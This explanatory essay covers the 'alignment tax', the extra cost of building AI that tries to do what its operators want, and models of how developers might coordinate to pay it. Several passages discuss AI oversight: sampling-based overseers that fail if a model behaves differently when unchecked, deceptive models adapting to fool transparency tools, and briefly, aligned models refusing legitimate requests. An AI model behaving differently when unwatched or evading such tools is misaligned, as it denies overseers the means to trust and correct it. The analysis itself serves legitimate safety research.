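# The alignment tax: reducing the cost of safe AI or getting it paid

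## What is the alignment tax, and where did the idea come from?

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up or additionally spends to build an AI system that tries to do what its operators want, compared with the best system it could have built without that requirement. That alternative system is called the unaligned baseline, and it may never exist. The tax can take the form of weaker performance, more money, more staff effort or delay. AI safety researchers care about its size because developers have a reason to skip alignment if doing so gets them a stronger or cheaper system, and more reason if competitors are already skipping it.

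LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum that hosts much of the debate, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because the costs include developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. Some writers call it the safety tax.

Suppose one number could express what a system is worth to its developer after all costs, and call it U for the unaligned baseline and A for the aligned system. The tax is then U − A, or (U − A)/U as a share of the baseline. If A equals U, the share is 0. LessWrong's contributors call this case No Tax, and it leaves a developer no reason to deploy an unaligned system. If A is 0, the share is 1. They call this case Max Tax, and because aligning the system destroys all its usefulness, the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. Replacing a powerful AI system with a spreadsheet would come close to Max Tax, since the spreadsheet is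 perfectly safe but lacks most of what people wanted from the AI. If A exceeds U, the tax is negative, and alignment work has made the product better.

Alignment can become useless in practice long before the tax takes all of the baseline's value. A system that keeps 60% of that value may be worth having on its own, but few customers will choose it if a rival offers all of it. So the tax a developer can bear depends on what other developers do. Paul Christiano, who did the most to spread the term and once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, therefore pairs research that reduces the tax with efforts to get developers to pay what remains.

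Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defines "aligned" narrowly: a system A is aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. Christiano (2019), in *AI alignment landscape*, calls this intent alignment. A human assistant who buys apples because they believe H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. The tax therefore excludes the cost of making a system more knowledgeable or of locking it in a secure box to cope with bad motives it already has. Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. The objective that developers trained it on is a poor guide, just as it would be wrong to conclude that humans are trying to maximize reproductive fitness because evolution optimized them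 for it.

Paul Christiano also introduced the term "prosaic AI" in November 2016. It means advanced AI that people build by scaling and refining known machine-learning methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and argued that researchers could start work on aligning such a system at once because they could already write code for roughly that kind of system. Under this assumption, the alignment tax has a more definite baseline. If advanced AI comes from large neural networks and reinforcement learning, an aligned system has to keep pace with systems built that way, and if a safe design needs a slower route to AI, the delay counts as part of the tax. Large language models have since fit the description of prosaic AI well.

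Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplied some of the first measurements of the tax. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked competing outputs from the model, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively, and each required wages, computing power and time. Ouyang and colleagues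 note that this process fits the model's behaviour to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. A model can earn high ratings without trying to help anyone, so the tax measured for RLHF is at best an approximation of the tax for intent alignment.

### From a delay to a benchmark score

Christiano published most of the idea two years before it was named. On 6 February 2017 he listed three properties that he wanted from an alignment technique: security, competitiveness and scalability. A competitive technique would produce a benign AI as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means, without needing much more data or computation or giving up methods that other developers would use. He then relaxed this requirement slightly, allowing alignment to use extra resources as long as their share of the total shrank towards zero as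 systems became more powerful. He already used the word "pay", writing that he expected society to be willing to pay some efficiency cost for reliable alignment.

Sixteen days later Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the alignment problem, posed a narrower question in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad, human-like abilities.) He compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of producing an aligned AI above 25%. The other cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more serial time, meaning time for steps that must follow one another, or two years more, whichever is less. For example, the careful project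 would take at least one extra year if the reckless one took two years, and at least two extra years if it took more than four.

On the page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia, he first argued from engineering precedent. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Surgeons could work faster if they operated on large plants and were allowed to kill a tenth of them. He also argued that a team that does not deeply understand its system cannot tell which part will nearly fail, so it has to strengthen every part. For example, nobody knew in advance that the O-rings were the part of the Space Shuttle to worry about. His list of likely delays includes a second AI that inspects the first, human approval of every major action, and a ban on renting commercial cloud servers. He suspected that people who doubt the 50% figure are making an ordinary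 planning mistake by treating the best case as the normal one.

This is good evidence that the alignment tax is above zero, but weak evidence for any particular figure. Yudkowsky chose the precedents himself, and they all support the same conclusion. The NASA figure measures money, which is a poor guide to serial time. Comparing finishing dates also leaves out part of the gap between the two projects, because several of his precautions limit what the careful project's AI may do, while the reckless project ends with an unlimited superintelligence.

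The page does not use the word "tax". In March 2018 Christiano was more specific about the other side of the comparison, describing possibly-unaligned AI systems as the benchmark that alignment researchers have to compete with. The AI Alignment Forum republished his posts as a sequence from late 2018 into 2019, including the February 2017 piece in January 2019.

The name spread from a talk that Christiano gave later that year at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the talk contains the first recorded use, and Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He most likely had the Arbital page in mind, which EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists as further reading. But it is hard to tie the credit to a specific text, because Yudkowsky did not use the term on that page and Christiano's own demand for competitiveness predates it by sixteen days.

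When Christiano posted his slides that October, Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, commented on where the tax appears in them. The main chart divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence, and coping with the effects of AI, and it shows the tax only under alignment. Shah broadly agreed with that placement because he thought a powerful system with the right motives would check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions, so its reliability in other respects would matter less. But he also expected extra work under the third heading, and thought it was missing because the slide lacked space.

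Machine-learning researchers then took up the term and changed what it measured. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, a much broader definition than a system with the right motives. They gave a language model a 4,600-word prompt of invented conversations with a helpful assistant and compared its test scores with those of the same model without the prompt. The prompt lowered the scores of small models but hardly affected those of large ones. Ouyang and colleagues, who describe that study as concurrent with their own, used the term for the drop in some of GPT-3's benchmark scores after RLHF.

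Both papers compare the aligned model with the same model before treatment. This baseline is easy to measure, but it can differ from the best system the developer could have built. If a company avoids a powerful training method because it cannot make the results safe, neither its aligned model nor the untreated version benefits from that method, so a before-and-after test would show no tax even though the true one may be large. The baseline can also be too weak because raw language models continue a text without regard for what the user wants. A company with no interest in alignment would still train its model to follow instructions, because customers pay for that. An aligned model that beats the raw one may therefore still be no better than what such a company would sell.

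### Three taxes and three kinds of competition

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, split the cost into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Readers were discussing the piece on LessWrong by January 2023.

A model incurs a performance tax on a capability if alignment lowers its performance there from Z to Z′. Researchers usually report the drop in benchmark points, which are hard to convert into money. Leike instead proposes measuring how much more inference compute (the computing power used to run the model) the aligned model needs to get back to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. For example, if the model has to write two answers to every question and only the better one is kept (best-of-2), the compute doubles and the tax is 100%. Leike's other example is best-of-4 on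 a tenth of all tasks, which he puts at 40%. By his definition it should be 30%, because out of every ten tasks, nine use one unit of compute each and the tenth uses four, for a total of 13 units instead of 10.

The measure works only when repeated attempts can recover the performance lost to alignment and there is some way to pick the best attempt. If an aligned model refuses a legitimate request every time, no amount of extra compute restores the performance, so the tax on that capability has no finite value.

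The development tax covers researchers' time, human labelers, and the computing power used for alignment training. Leike guessed that for InstructGPT it was between 5% and 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. He thought most of it does not depend on the model's size, so the same effort would be a smaller percentage of the cost of a more expensive model, although in practice companies assign larger teams to larger models. He excluded the search for a permanent solution to alignment because he thought today's models do not need one.

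The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later cut it to three by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect the saving to last indefinitely. Once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI help to judge it, and the infrastructure for that was still being built when he wrote.

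Daniel Kokotajlo had made nearly the same distinctions almost three years earlier. In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), a post for the research group AI Impacts, he calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can create it about as soon. He later noted that Leike had independently arrived at a very similar scheme, and that he somewhat preferred Leike's.

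Kokotajlo's performance category matches Leike's performance tax, and his date category matches Leike's time-to-deployment tax. His cost category fits Leike's development tax less neatly because it includes the cost of running a system. Leike's development tax stops when the model is ready, and his compute measure counts running costs under the performance tax. A larger difference is that Leike compares a model with its own unaligned version, while Kokotajlo compares it with whatever rivals have built. A company with a long lead can therefore remain competitive despite a heavy tax, and a weak company can be uncompetitive even with no tax.

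Suppose a company aligns a model, and the result scores 2% lower on a benchmark, costs 5% more to train and ships six weeks late. These figures can't be added into a single total, because one is a share of a test score, another is a share of a budget and the third is a length of time. They also overlap, since part of the extra 5% may be wages for those six weeks, and a bigger budget might have shortened the delay.

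Converting each cost into dollars seems to help. Suppose training costs $100 million, so the extra 5% is a one-time $5 million. Suppose also that the company can restore the lost 2% by using best-of-2 on one task in five. That takes 20% more inference compute, which adds $40 million a year to a running bill of $200 million. If the model would bring in $10 million a week, the six-week delay loses $60 million. The total for the first year is $105 million. The delay happens only once, but the extra inference cost recurs every year and exceeds the loss from the delay after eighteen months, so which is larger depends on how long the model stays on sale. The $60 million also assumes that customers wait. If a rival launches in the third week and they stay with it, the loss continues for years.

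In an ordinary market for language models, then, the 2% deserves the most attention, even though it looks small. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because customers can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and won fewer users. He adds that the products differed in other ways, so this is only a loose correlation. The example also concerns content restrictions rather than a system's motives.

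Kokotajlo offers three larger contests as illustrations, not forecasts. In the first, AI systems reach a level at which one of them improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. The outcome depends almost entirely on who gets there first, so a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but 100 days later, loses. The invented company's 2% and 5% hardly matter here, but its six-week delay is fatal if a reckless rival is five weeks behind and harmless if the rival is ten weeks behind. Kokotajlo later softened this case because a handful of responsible projects might choose to wait for a safer design.

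His second contest is a world economy that fills up with AI systems over several decades. Six weeks is negligible over that span, but the 20% on running costs applies to every copy of the model for as long as anyone uses it. In the third, powerful factions spend most of a decade outmanoeuvring one another, and the side with the cleverest AI advisers wins. Money hardly matters in that contest. Whether the 2% matters depends on which questions the model now gets wrong, and an average score doesn't show that. The model would advise just as well if it had lost the 2% in French translation, but might not if it had lost it in strategic planning.

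In the LessWrong discussion of *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Christiano replied that performance and cost don't need separate names, because developers can usually trade one for the other. He preferred a single description, "competitive with X% overhead". Even with nuclear weapons, he said, one can ask how much more an equally destructive conventional bombing campaign would cost. Kokotajlo answered that the exchange rate between performance and cost depends on the type of competition. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in the slow economic scenario, and to a hundredth in the struggle between factions. Both men seem right within limits. Christiano's single figure works for a small tax in a known market, as in the step from 2% to 20% above. But nobody can give that figure for a system whose future use is unknown, and the discussion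 doesn't account for the six weeks.

Leike regards even an enormous performance tax as tolerable for one use of AI, alignment research, because a system that does this research has no customers to lose. Suppose that, without a performance tax, the necessary research would cost 1% of the budget for the next generation of AI. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%. Delay is more serious than the added expense, because if alignment research falls behind the growth of AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down together or stop. Leike adds the condition that the next generation must not have a much higher performance tax than the current one, or the taxes will compound from each generation to the next.

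## What does it mean to reduce the tax, and what does it mean to pay it?

The chart in Christiano's 2019 talk begins with everything that has to happen for AI to go well. One level gives two responses to the tax, reducing it through research and getting developers to pay what remains.

### The 2019 breakdown

Rohin Shah went through the chart level by level in the Alignment Newsletter in April 2020. The tax falls under alignment, not under competence or coping with AI's effects. Christiano defines competence broadly, to include understanding humans well and most work on reliability and robustness, which means keeping a system from failing in conditions its developers did not prepare it for.

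This leaves the cost of fixing failures of competence out of the alignment tax. In 2018, for example, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a street with a bicycle. *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (Shah, 2019) summarizes the accident report, which found that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers and ignored an object's past movements whenever it reclassified the object. The software also delayed planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber worried about false alarms. Uber later removed that delay, apparently without getting more false alarms. These were failures of competence, and the cost of fixing them would belong to the alignment tax only if the car had been trying to do something other than what Uber wanted.

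Spending on the same technique can count as spending on competence or as part of the tax. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train it to handle them. If they do this so that a car brakes for cyclists, the expense counts as spending on competence. Shah points out that they may also need it to ensure that a system's good motives hold up in unusual situations, and then the expense is part of the tax. A company probably wouldn't separate the two in its accounts.

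Shah found two places in the chart for policy work, which can improve society's ability to pay for the extra technical work and help society cope with what AI does. He thought better coordination often helps with both, and gave the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. The debate over publishing it led researchers to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which Shah counted as technical work, and to coordinate on when to hold models back, which he counted as coping with AI's effects. One could easily swap these labels, since a developer that holds back a model gives something up, much as a taxpayer does, while a text detector helps people live with models already in use. The worry about GPT-2 was also much more about what people would do with it than about the model's motives, so the case is an example of coordination in general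 more than of paying an alignment tax.

### Two ways to reduce the tax

Researchers can improve the algorithms that are already easy to align, or they can find ways to align the algorithms that developers already use.

Improving algorithms that are easy to align reduces the tax only if they improve faster than the leading ones. Suppose the leading algorithm is worth 100 to a developer and a safer one is worth 60, so the tax is 40% of the leading algorithm's value. Researchers then improve the safer algorithm until it is worth 90. If the leading algorithm is still worth 100, the tax falls to 10%, but if it has reached 150, the tax is still 40%. This is why LessWrong's contributors write of advancing alignable algorithms "differentially", meaning faster than the rest. Doing so is hard for a small research field, since most developers put their money into whatever already works best.

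Christiano works on aligning the algorithms that developers already use. Ideally, he would find a general way to turn any algorithm in a whole class, such as deep reinforcement learning, into an aligned version. Any later improvement to the ordinary algorithm would then automatically improve the aligned version, so the moving baseline would no longer be a problem.

Christiano (2017) set out this problem in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January of that year. Certain ingredients produce a "benchmark AI", and an unknown step, which he marked with question marks, has to produce an "aligned analog" of it. The analog must be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and must remain so as the ingredients improve. He noted that this is a different problem for each possible AI. If researchers can't solve it, he wrote, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment.

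The benchmark is a concrete version of the unaligned baseline. The researcher picks a type of network, a training method and some hardware, works out what system this combination would produce if nobody cared about alignment, and tries to design a safe system that matches it. Comparing a safe design with the best AI that anyone might build would be too vague.

In a later exchange with a critic, Christiano described the missing step as a recipe that starts from a research programme that might lead to powerful AI. Such a programme might look for better neural network designs and training algorithms and run them on ever more hardware. The recipe uses the programme's intermediate products, in this case the designs, algorithms and hardware, to build a benign AI that is competitive with whatever the programme would have produced, without first building the unaligned AI and then repairing it.

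RLHF partly achieves the goal of an alignment method that can be reused as AI improves. The developer keeps the network and the reinforcement-learning algorithm but changes the reward, and can later swap in a bigger network or a better algorithm without inventing a new alignment method. RLHF falls short because high ratings do not guarantee intent alignment.

Christiano expected such a recipe to exist for some research programmes and not for others. His critic pointed out that two programmes might each have a recipe and still combine into a powerful system that neither recipe can align. Christiano planned to get a recipe working for one technique, then another, then the combination, guessing as he went which combinations developers would deploy.

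He also thought that a failed attempt to reduce the tax could help to get it paid. If he could demonstrate that a research programme has no recipe, he thought he could convince people to treat it with care, either by switching to a different programme or by agreeing on other precautions. The critic doubted this, because people would assume that somebody else could still find a competitive aligned design. That seems a fair objection, because showing that one design is hard to align does not show that all the alternatives are worse. But such a demonstration would at least give regulators and companies something specific to be careful about, which a general warning does not.

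By 2018 Christiano had narrowed his goal, for the time being, to matching two AI techniques. He described them in *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano 2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One was model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The other was the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which also searches through possible future moves. He chose them because he thought they were the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term and were particularly hard to align, and that working on them would probably produce methods that work for other kinds of AI.

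That exclusion turned out to matter, because today's language models get much of their ability from imitating human text before any reinforcement learning begins. A commenter on the prize post agreed that it was reasonable to limit the benchmark, but argued that a safe method should at least compete with minor variations of itself. Christiano's approach breaks tasks into small pieces as a precaution. If bigger pieces work better, a rival can copy the method without that precaution and have a stronger system.

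The lower levels of the chart cover Christiano's own research, and his slide highlights where he spent most of his time. Among algorithms that plan, deduce or learn, he chose those that learn. (Shah was not sure the rest of the chart would make as much sense for powerful deductive systems.) Christiano then separated outer alignment, which is finding a training objective that rewards aligned behaviour, from inner alignment, which is making sure the trained system pursues that objective. He worked mainly on outer alignment for systems that outperform the people who train them. His approach was to build a better teacher through amplification, in which a person works with copies of the AI to judge answers the person could not judge alone.

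A post on Arbital proposes that an aligned system with only 10% of the efficiency of its unaligned counterpart could oversee the training of an efficient aligned one. Suppose the overseer uses ten units of computing power to check a decision that the system in training makes with one. Checking every decision would multiply the computing power needed by eleven, but checking one in a hundred would add only 10%, and one in a thousand would add 1%. A 90% tax on the overseer could therefore become a tax of a few per cent on the trained system. This saving depends on the trained system behaving just as well when its decisions aren't checked, and machine-learning systems can behave very badly in situations that were rare or absent in training.

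If that assumption fails, the developer has a cheap system that only looks aligned, and the tax has not fallen. Another comment on *Prize for probable problems* suggests this could be worse than having no method. Policymakers who would refuse an obviously dangerous AI might accept one that seems somewhat safer, particularly if they were trying to win a war or keep up with an economic competitor.

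### Sublinear cost

Christiano expected alignment to take some extra work. In the exchange about the recipe, he first asked for the extra work to stay fixed however large the project, then withdrew this as too strong. He settled on asking for it to grow sublinearly, which his February 2017 post also allows. If R is the total resources used on a system and C is the part used for alignment research and run-time overhead, C/R has to fall towards zero as R grows.

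Suppose that R is in millions of dollars, that more powerful systems cost more, and that alignment costs the square root of R. At R = 100, alignment costs 10, or 10% of the total. At R = 10,000, its cost rises to 100, but its share falls to 1%. If alignment always cost 10% of the total, it would cost 1,000 at R = 10,000. The table compares these two cases with a fixed cost and a barely sublinear one.

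| Cost of alignment | Share at R = 100 | Share at R = 10,000 | Share at R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Square root of R | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| R ÷ (5 × log₁₀ R) | 10% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Fixed share of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Leike's best-of-2 example fails this test because it doubles the running cost at any scale. An overseer passes if it needs to check a smaller share of decisions as the system grows, and if spending on the research behind it also grows more slowly than total spending.

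The criterion tests whether alignment's share of the total cost falls, not how large the cost is. The third row of the table meets it, but would still mean spending about $33 billion on alignment out of a trillion-dollar budget. A fixed share of 1% fails, although many companies would hardly notice it. The criterion also leaves out delay, because C measures resources and not calendar time. A method could therefore meet the criterion and still ship too late.

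Christiano set the bar so high for a practical reason. He thought researchers could easily tell whether a method was plausibly competitive, but had great difficulty estimating how far an uncompetitive one would fall behind. For example, an alignment method that forbids some training technique is clearly not competitive in general, but nobody knows how far the ban will set developers back until they know how important the technique becomes. Someone who settles for a method whose overhead is probably low enough can easily be too optimistic. That is a good reason to aim for sublinear overhead in research, but it doesn't justify rejecting a method with a small, fixed percentage overhead when someone has to decide what to deploy.

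Researchers disagree about whether any method can meet the criterion for very capable systems. Even if one does, its early users face the largest share, 10% in the square-root example, and must be willing or obliged to bear it.

### Four ways to pay

The simplest way to pay the tax is for a developer to accept it voluntarily. It might delay a release, run a slower but safer model, or spend money on oversight that customers never see. One way to bring this about, according to the Alignment Newsletter, is to convince important actors to care about alignment. A company can start right away, without negotiating with anyone. But this approach covers only the companies that were persuaded, and they may lose customers to the others.

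Developers can also agree to pay the tax together, which EA Forum's entry on the tax describes as helping groups to coordinate. Suppose two companies would each spend $10 million on safety tests if the other did, but neither wants to be the only one. A mutual promise solves the problem if both believe it, but each would save $10 million by secretly breaking it, so they need a way to check. The newsletter's example is the 2018 OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI before it did. Only one company made this promise, so it is a weaker case of coordination than the newsletter's wording implies, though it could still give another careful project less reason to rush.

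A government can make payment compulsory. In 2017 Christiano mentioned two forms of regulation: requiring adequate investment in alignment, and restricting the kinds of AI that developers may deploy. A company could meet a spending requirement by relabelling work it already planned to do, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it had. A restriction on deployment applies to the system itself, but enforcing it requires a test that distinguishes aligned systems from unaligned ones, and developing such a test is an unsolved research problem. Christiano thought either regulation would be hard to enforce even within one country.

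National law does not bind foreign companies, and a country that holds back its own industry risks being overtaken by a less careful one. Treaties extend the obligation to several states, each of which must enforce it at home and trust or verify that the others do the same. No world government can fine a state that cheats, so the parties rely on monitoring and on threats to withdraw or retaliate.

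Christiano argued that this coordination gets easier as the cost falls. But paying the tax also depends on research having produced a way to align the system. LessWrong's entry describes willingness to pay as accepting extra costs rather than deploying a system before it is aligned. If nobody knows how to align the system, the developer has to keep it off the market and give up everything it would have earned.

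### Shared tools

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) divides the subject in a way that makes research and coordination look less separate. Its "problem profile" covers the technical facts that affect how hard alignment is, and its "competence profile" covers civilization's capacity to respond. (Competence here belongs to people and institutions, whereas in Christiano's chart it belongs to the AI.) Alignment research and regulation are both responses. The technical facts determine the lowest achievable tax, and research brings the actual tax closer to it.

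A shared safety tool can both reduce the tax and help get it paid. Suppose three companies each need a transparency tool, which lets researchers look inside a model for signs that it is deceiving them. Developing one costs $20 million, so the companies would spend $60 million if each built its own. If one company publishes its tool and the other two adopt it for $2 million each, the tax falls to $24 million. The companies can then promise not to release a model that fails the tool's test, and because they all use the same test, each can understand and check the others' results. A regulator could later make the test a legal requirement.

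Both benefits depend on the tool working. The issue of Shah's newsletter that covered Christiano's chart also reported Matthew Barnett's argument that a deceptive model could adapt to fool transparency tools. Evan Hubinger replied that the tools only have to stop a model from becoming deceptive during training, not catch every deceptive model, and that this is much easier if deception develops gradually. If Hubinger is right, the three companies should run the test throughout training, not just before release. That would cost them more, and their agreement would have to cover models that outsiders have not yet seen.

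## Why would a smaller tax make coordination easier?

The three companies with a shared transparency tool would find their promise easier to make, and easier to keep, if passing the test cost them little. Christiano made the general version of this point in February 2017, in the post that set out his demand for competitiveness. His argument has five premises:

1. A developer cannot adopt a costly alignment method alone without falling behind, so it needs others to accept the same cost.
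2. Without coordination, the most efficient systems will come from whoever is willing to accept the greatest risk of catastrophe.
3. Regulation could prevent this race to the bottom, but it is hard to enforce, above all between states.
4. Society will be able and willing to pay some efficiency cost for reliable alignment.
5. The higher that cost, the harder the coordination problem.

He concluded that researchers should try to make the coordination problem as easy as possible, which means getting the cost down.

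Christiano said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people could ignore the race and take their time if everyone's property were completely secure. In practice, whoever develops technology faster ends up with a larger share of the world's resources, so nobody can go slowly alone. But he guessed that removing the competition would still leave perhaps a third of the problem, because most people want nicer things next year and would deploy AI as soon as it was practical. A lower tax deals with that impatience, whereas an agreement between rivals does not. He told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that users also have difficulty holding back alone. Someone who refuses to delegate work to an efficient AI has no comparable alternative, so opting out might be a very hard coordination problem.

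A developer with a long lead or a small tax can adopt a safer method alone, so the claim that none can is too strong. Christiano also gave no figure for how large a tax society would accept. But the argument depends most on the claim that a larger tax makes coordination harder, which he treated as obvious. "Harder" could mean that the parties need larger penalties, that they gain less from a deal, or that fewer of them will join. These don't always occur together.

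### A model with four developers

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Four developers each decide whether to pay an alignment tax of T. Each one that skips it adds an expected loss of 5 to every developer, including itself, because an accident with one company's system would hurt them all. A developer's total loss is therefore 5 for every developer that skips the tax, plus T if it pays the tax itself.

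Skipping the tax saves a developer T and costs it 5, whatever the others do. If T is below 5, each developer pays without an agreement. If T is above 5, each does better by skipping, so all four skip and each loses 20, whereas each would lose T if they all paid. When T is between 5 and 20, an agreement to pay therefore gains each developer 20 − T. But a developer that cheats while the other three comply loses 5 instead of T, so it gains T − 5. Above 20, an agreement would cost each developer more than it saves, so the four have no reason to make one unless they count the harm to outsiders.

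The agreement therefore needs a penalty. Suppose inspectors detect a cheat with probability q, and the cheat then pays a penalty F. A developer that thinks about cheating expects to lose q × F, so the penalty deters it if

F ≥ (T − 5)/q.

| Tax | Gain from an agreement | Gain from cheating | Penalty needed if q = 0.25 | Penalty needed if q = 0.5 | Penalty needed if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
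| 6 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 18 | 2 | 13 | 52 | 26 | 13 |

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, raising the tax from 12 to 18 raises the necessary penalty from 14 to 26. It also cuts each developer's gain from the agreement from 8 to 2. The four developers then need a harsher agreement and have less reason to sign it, and both effects support Christiano's claim.

How much a reduction helps depends on where the tax starts. With q at 0.5, a cut from 18 to 16 lowers the penalty from 26 to 22, but the developers still need an agreement, inspectors and a way to collect penalties. A cut from 6 to 4 removes the need for all of these. A cut from 21 to 19 makes an agreement worthwhile, but each developer gains only 1 and the penalty has to be 28. Small reductions matter most near a threshold, and getting below 5 helps far more than getting below 20.

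Both thresholds depend on how much harm the developers expect, and they may disagree about that. Suppose one of the four expects each skipped tax to harm it by 1 instead of 5. It will pay the tax without an agreement only if the tax is below 1, and will see a benefit in an agreement only if the tax is below 4. At a tax of 4.5, the other three pay without an agreement, while the sceptic skips the tax and has the most efficient system on the market. Christiano described this situation, in which whoever accepts the most risk gets ahead. Research could solve the problem by cutting the tax to below 1. Evidence that persuaded the sceptic to expect a harm of 5 would also solve it, even if the tax stayed at 4.5.

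### Catching cheats

Better verification can help as much as a smaller tax. At a tax of 18, the penalty needed to deter cheating is 26 if inspectors catch half of all cheats and 13 if they catch every one. If they still caught only half, the tax would have to fall to 11.5 to bring the necessary penalty down to 13.

Penalties usually have a ceiling, because laws cap fines and a company can't pay more than it has. Better detection is especially useful when they do. If the largest possible penalty is 14 and inspectors catch a share q of cheats, the highest tax the agreement can enforce is 5 + 14q. That is 8.5 if inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, 12 if they catch half and 17.6 if they catch nine in ten.

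*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a much larger sacrifice, a pause in frontier AI development by two rival countries. If one country is caught cheating, the other restarts and both race. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1.0 if both race. Undetected cheating therefore gains a country 0.7, and detection lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. Cheating becomes a bad bet once the chance of detection exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At that threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time.

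Monitoring also has a cost, and neither country will accept one greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. More monitoring is needed as the pause goes on, because growing computing power lets a cheater catch up faster. A country that started six months behind would take 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it cheated after two years, so inspectors would have to detect the cheating sooner. With Gan's figures, an agreement is possible until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, so the exact months mean little. The more informative result is that the cost of monitoring alone can determine whether any agreement is possible.

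In the four-developer model, too, no developer will spend more on inspections than the agreement is worth to it, which is 8 at a tax of 12 but only 2 at a tax of 18. A smaller tax therefore leaves more money for inspections as well as making cheating less tempting. Four developers can watch one another more easily than a larger group could, but *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) cautions that small numbers do not remove the cost of verifying each deal. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) presents a model in which news media investigate AI products and tell users which are safe. Cooperation in that model can fail if safe AI costs too much or if the media's reports are too unreliable.

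### Trust and the other conditions for cooperation

The four-developer model leaves out trust, because a developer gains T − 5 by skipping whether or not the others pay. In a real market, a developer that pays alone may lose customers to those that don't, so its choice depends on what it expects them to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, allow for this. They consider two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. (Responsible development includes protection against misuse and attention to wider social effects, so it costs more than alignment alone.) A company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is rational when

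p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Each of the five letters gives a condition that favours cooperation:

- High trust: each company is confident that the other will cooperate (p is high).
- Shared upside: both do well if both cooperate (a is high).
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much (b is not too low).
- Low advantage: a company that defects alone doesn't gain much (c is low).
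- Shared downside: both do badly if both defect (d is low).

A smaller tax improves two of these. Suppose that a is 10, b is 0, c is 8 and d is 4. A company will then cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above two-thirds. If research reduces the cost of responsible development by 1, a rises to 11 and b to 1, while c and d stay the same because a defector doesn't bear that cost. The threshold then falls to one-half, so a company that is 60% confident in its rival would have defected before but will now cooperate. Its rival can work this out, and so has more reason to trust it. As Askell and colleagues point out, better incentives raise trust and more trust improves incentives, though a loss of trust can spread in the same way. A smaller tax may therefore help more than the four-developer model implies.

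Developers and governments can also improve these conditions without reducing the alignment tax. Fines reduce what a developer gains by defecting while others cooperate. Early access to new computing hardware could reward companies that meet a safety standard. Companies can open their work to outside scrutiny in small steps, so that none gains much by cheating at any one step. But when the leading developers are close together, they have more to gain from cheating, and a small reduction in the tax may not offset that.

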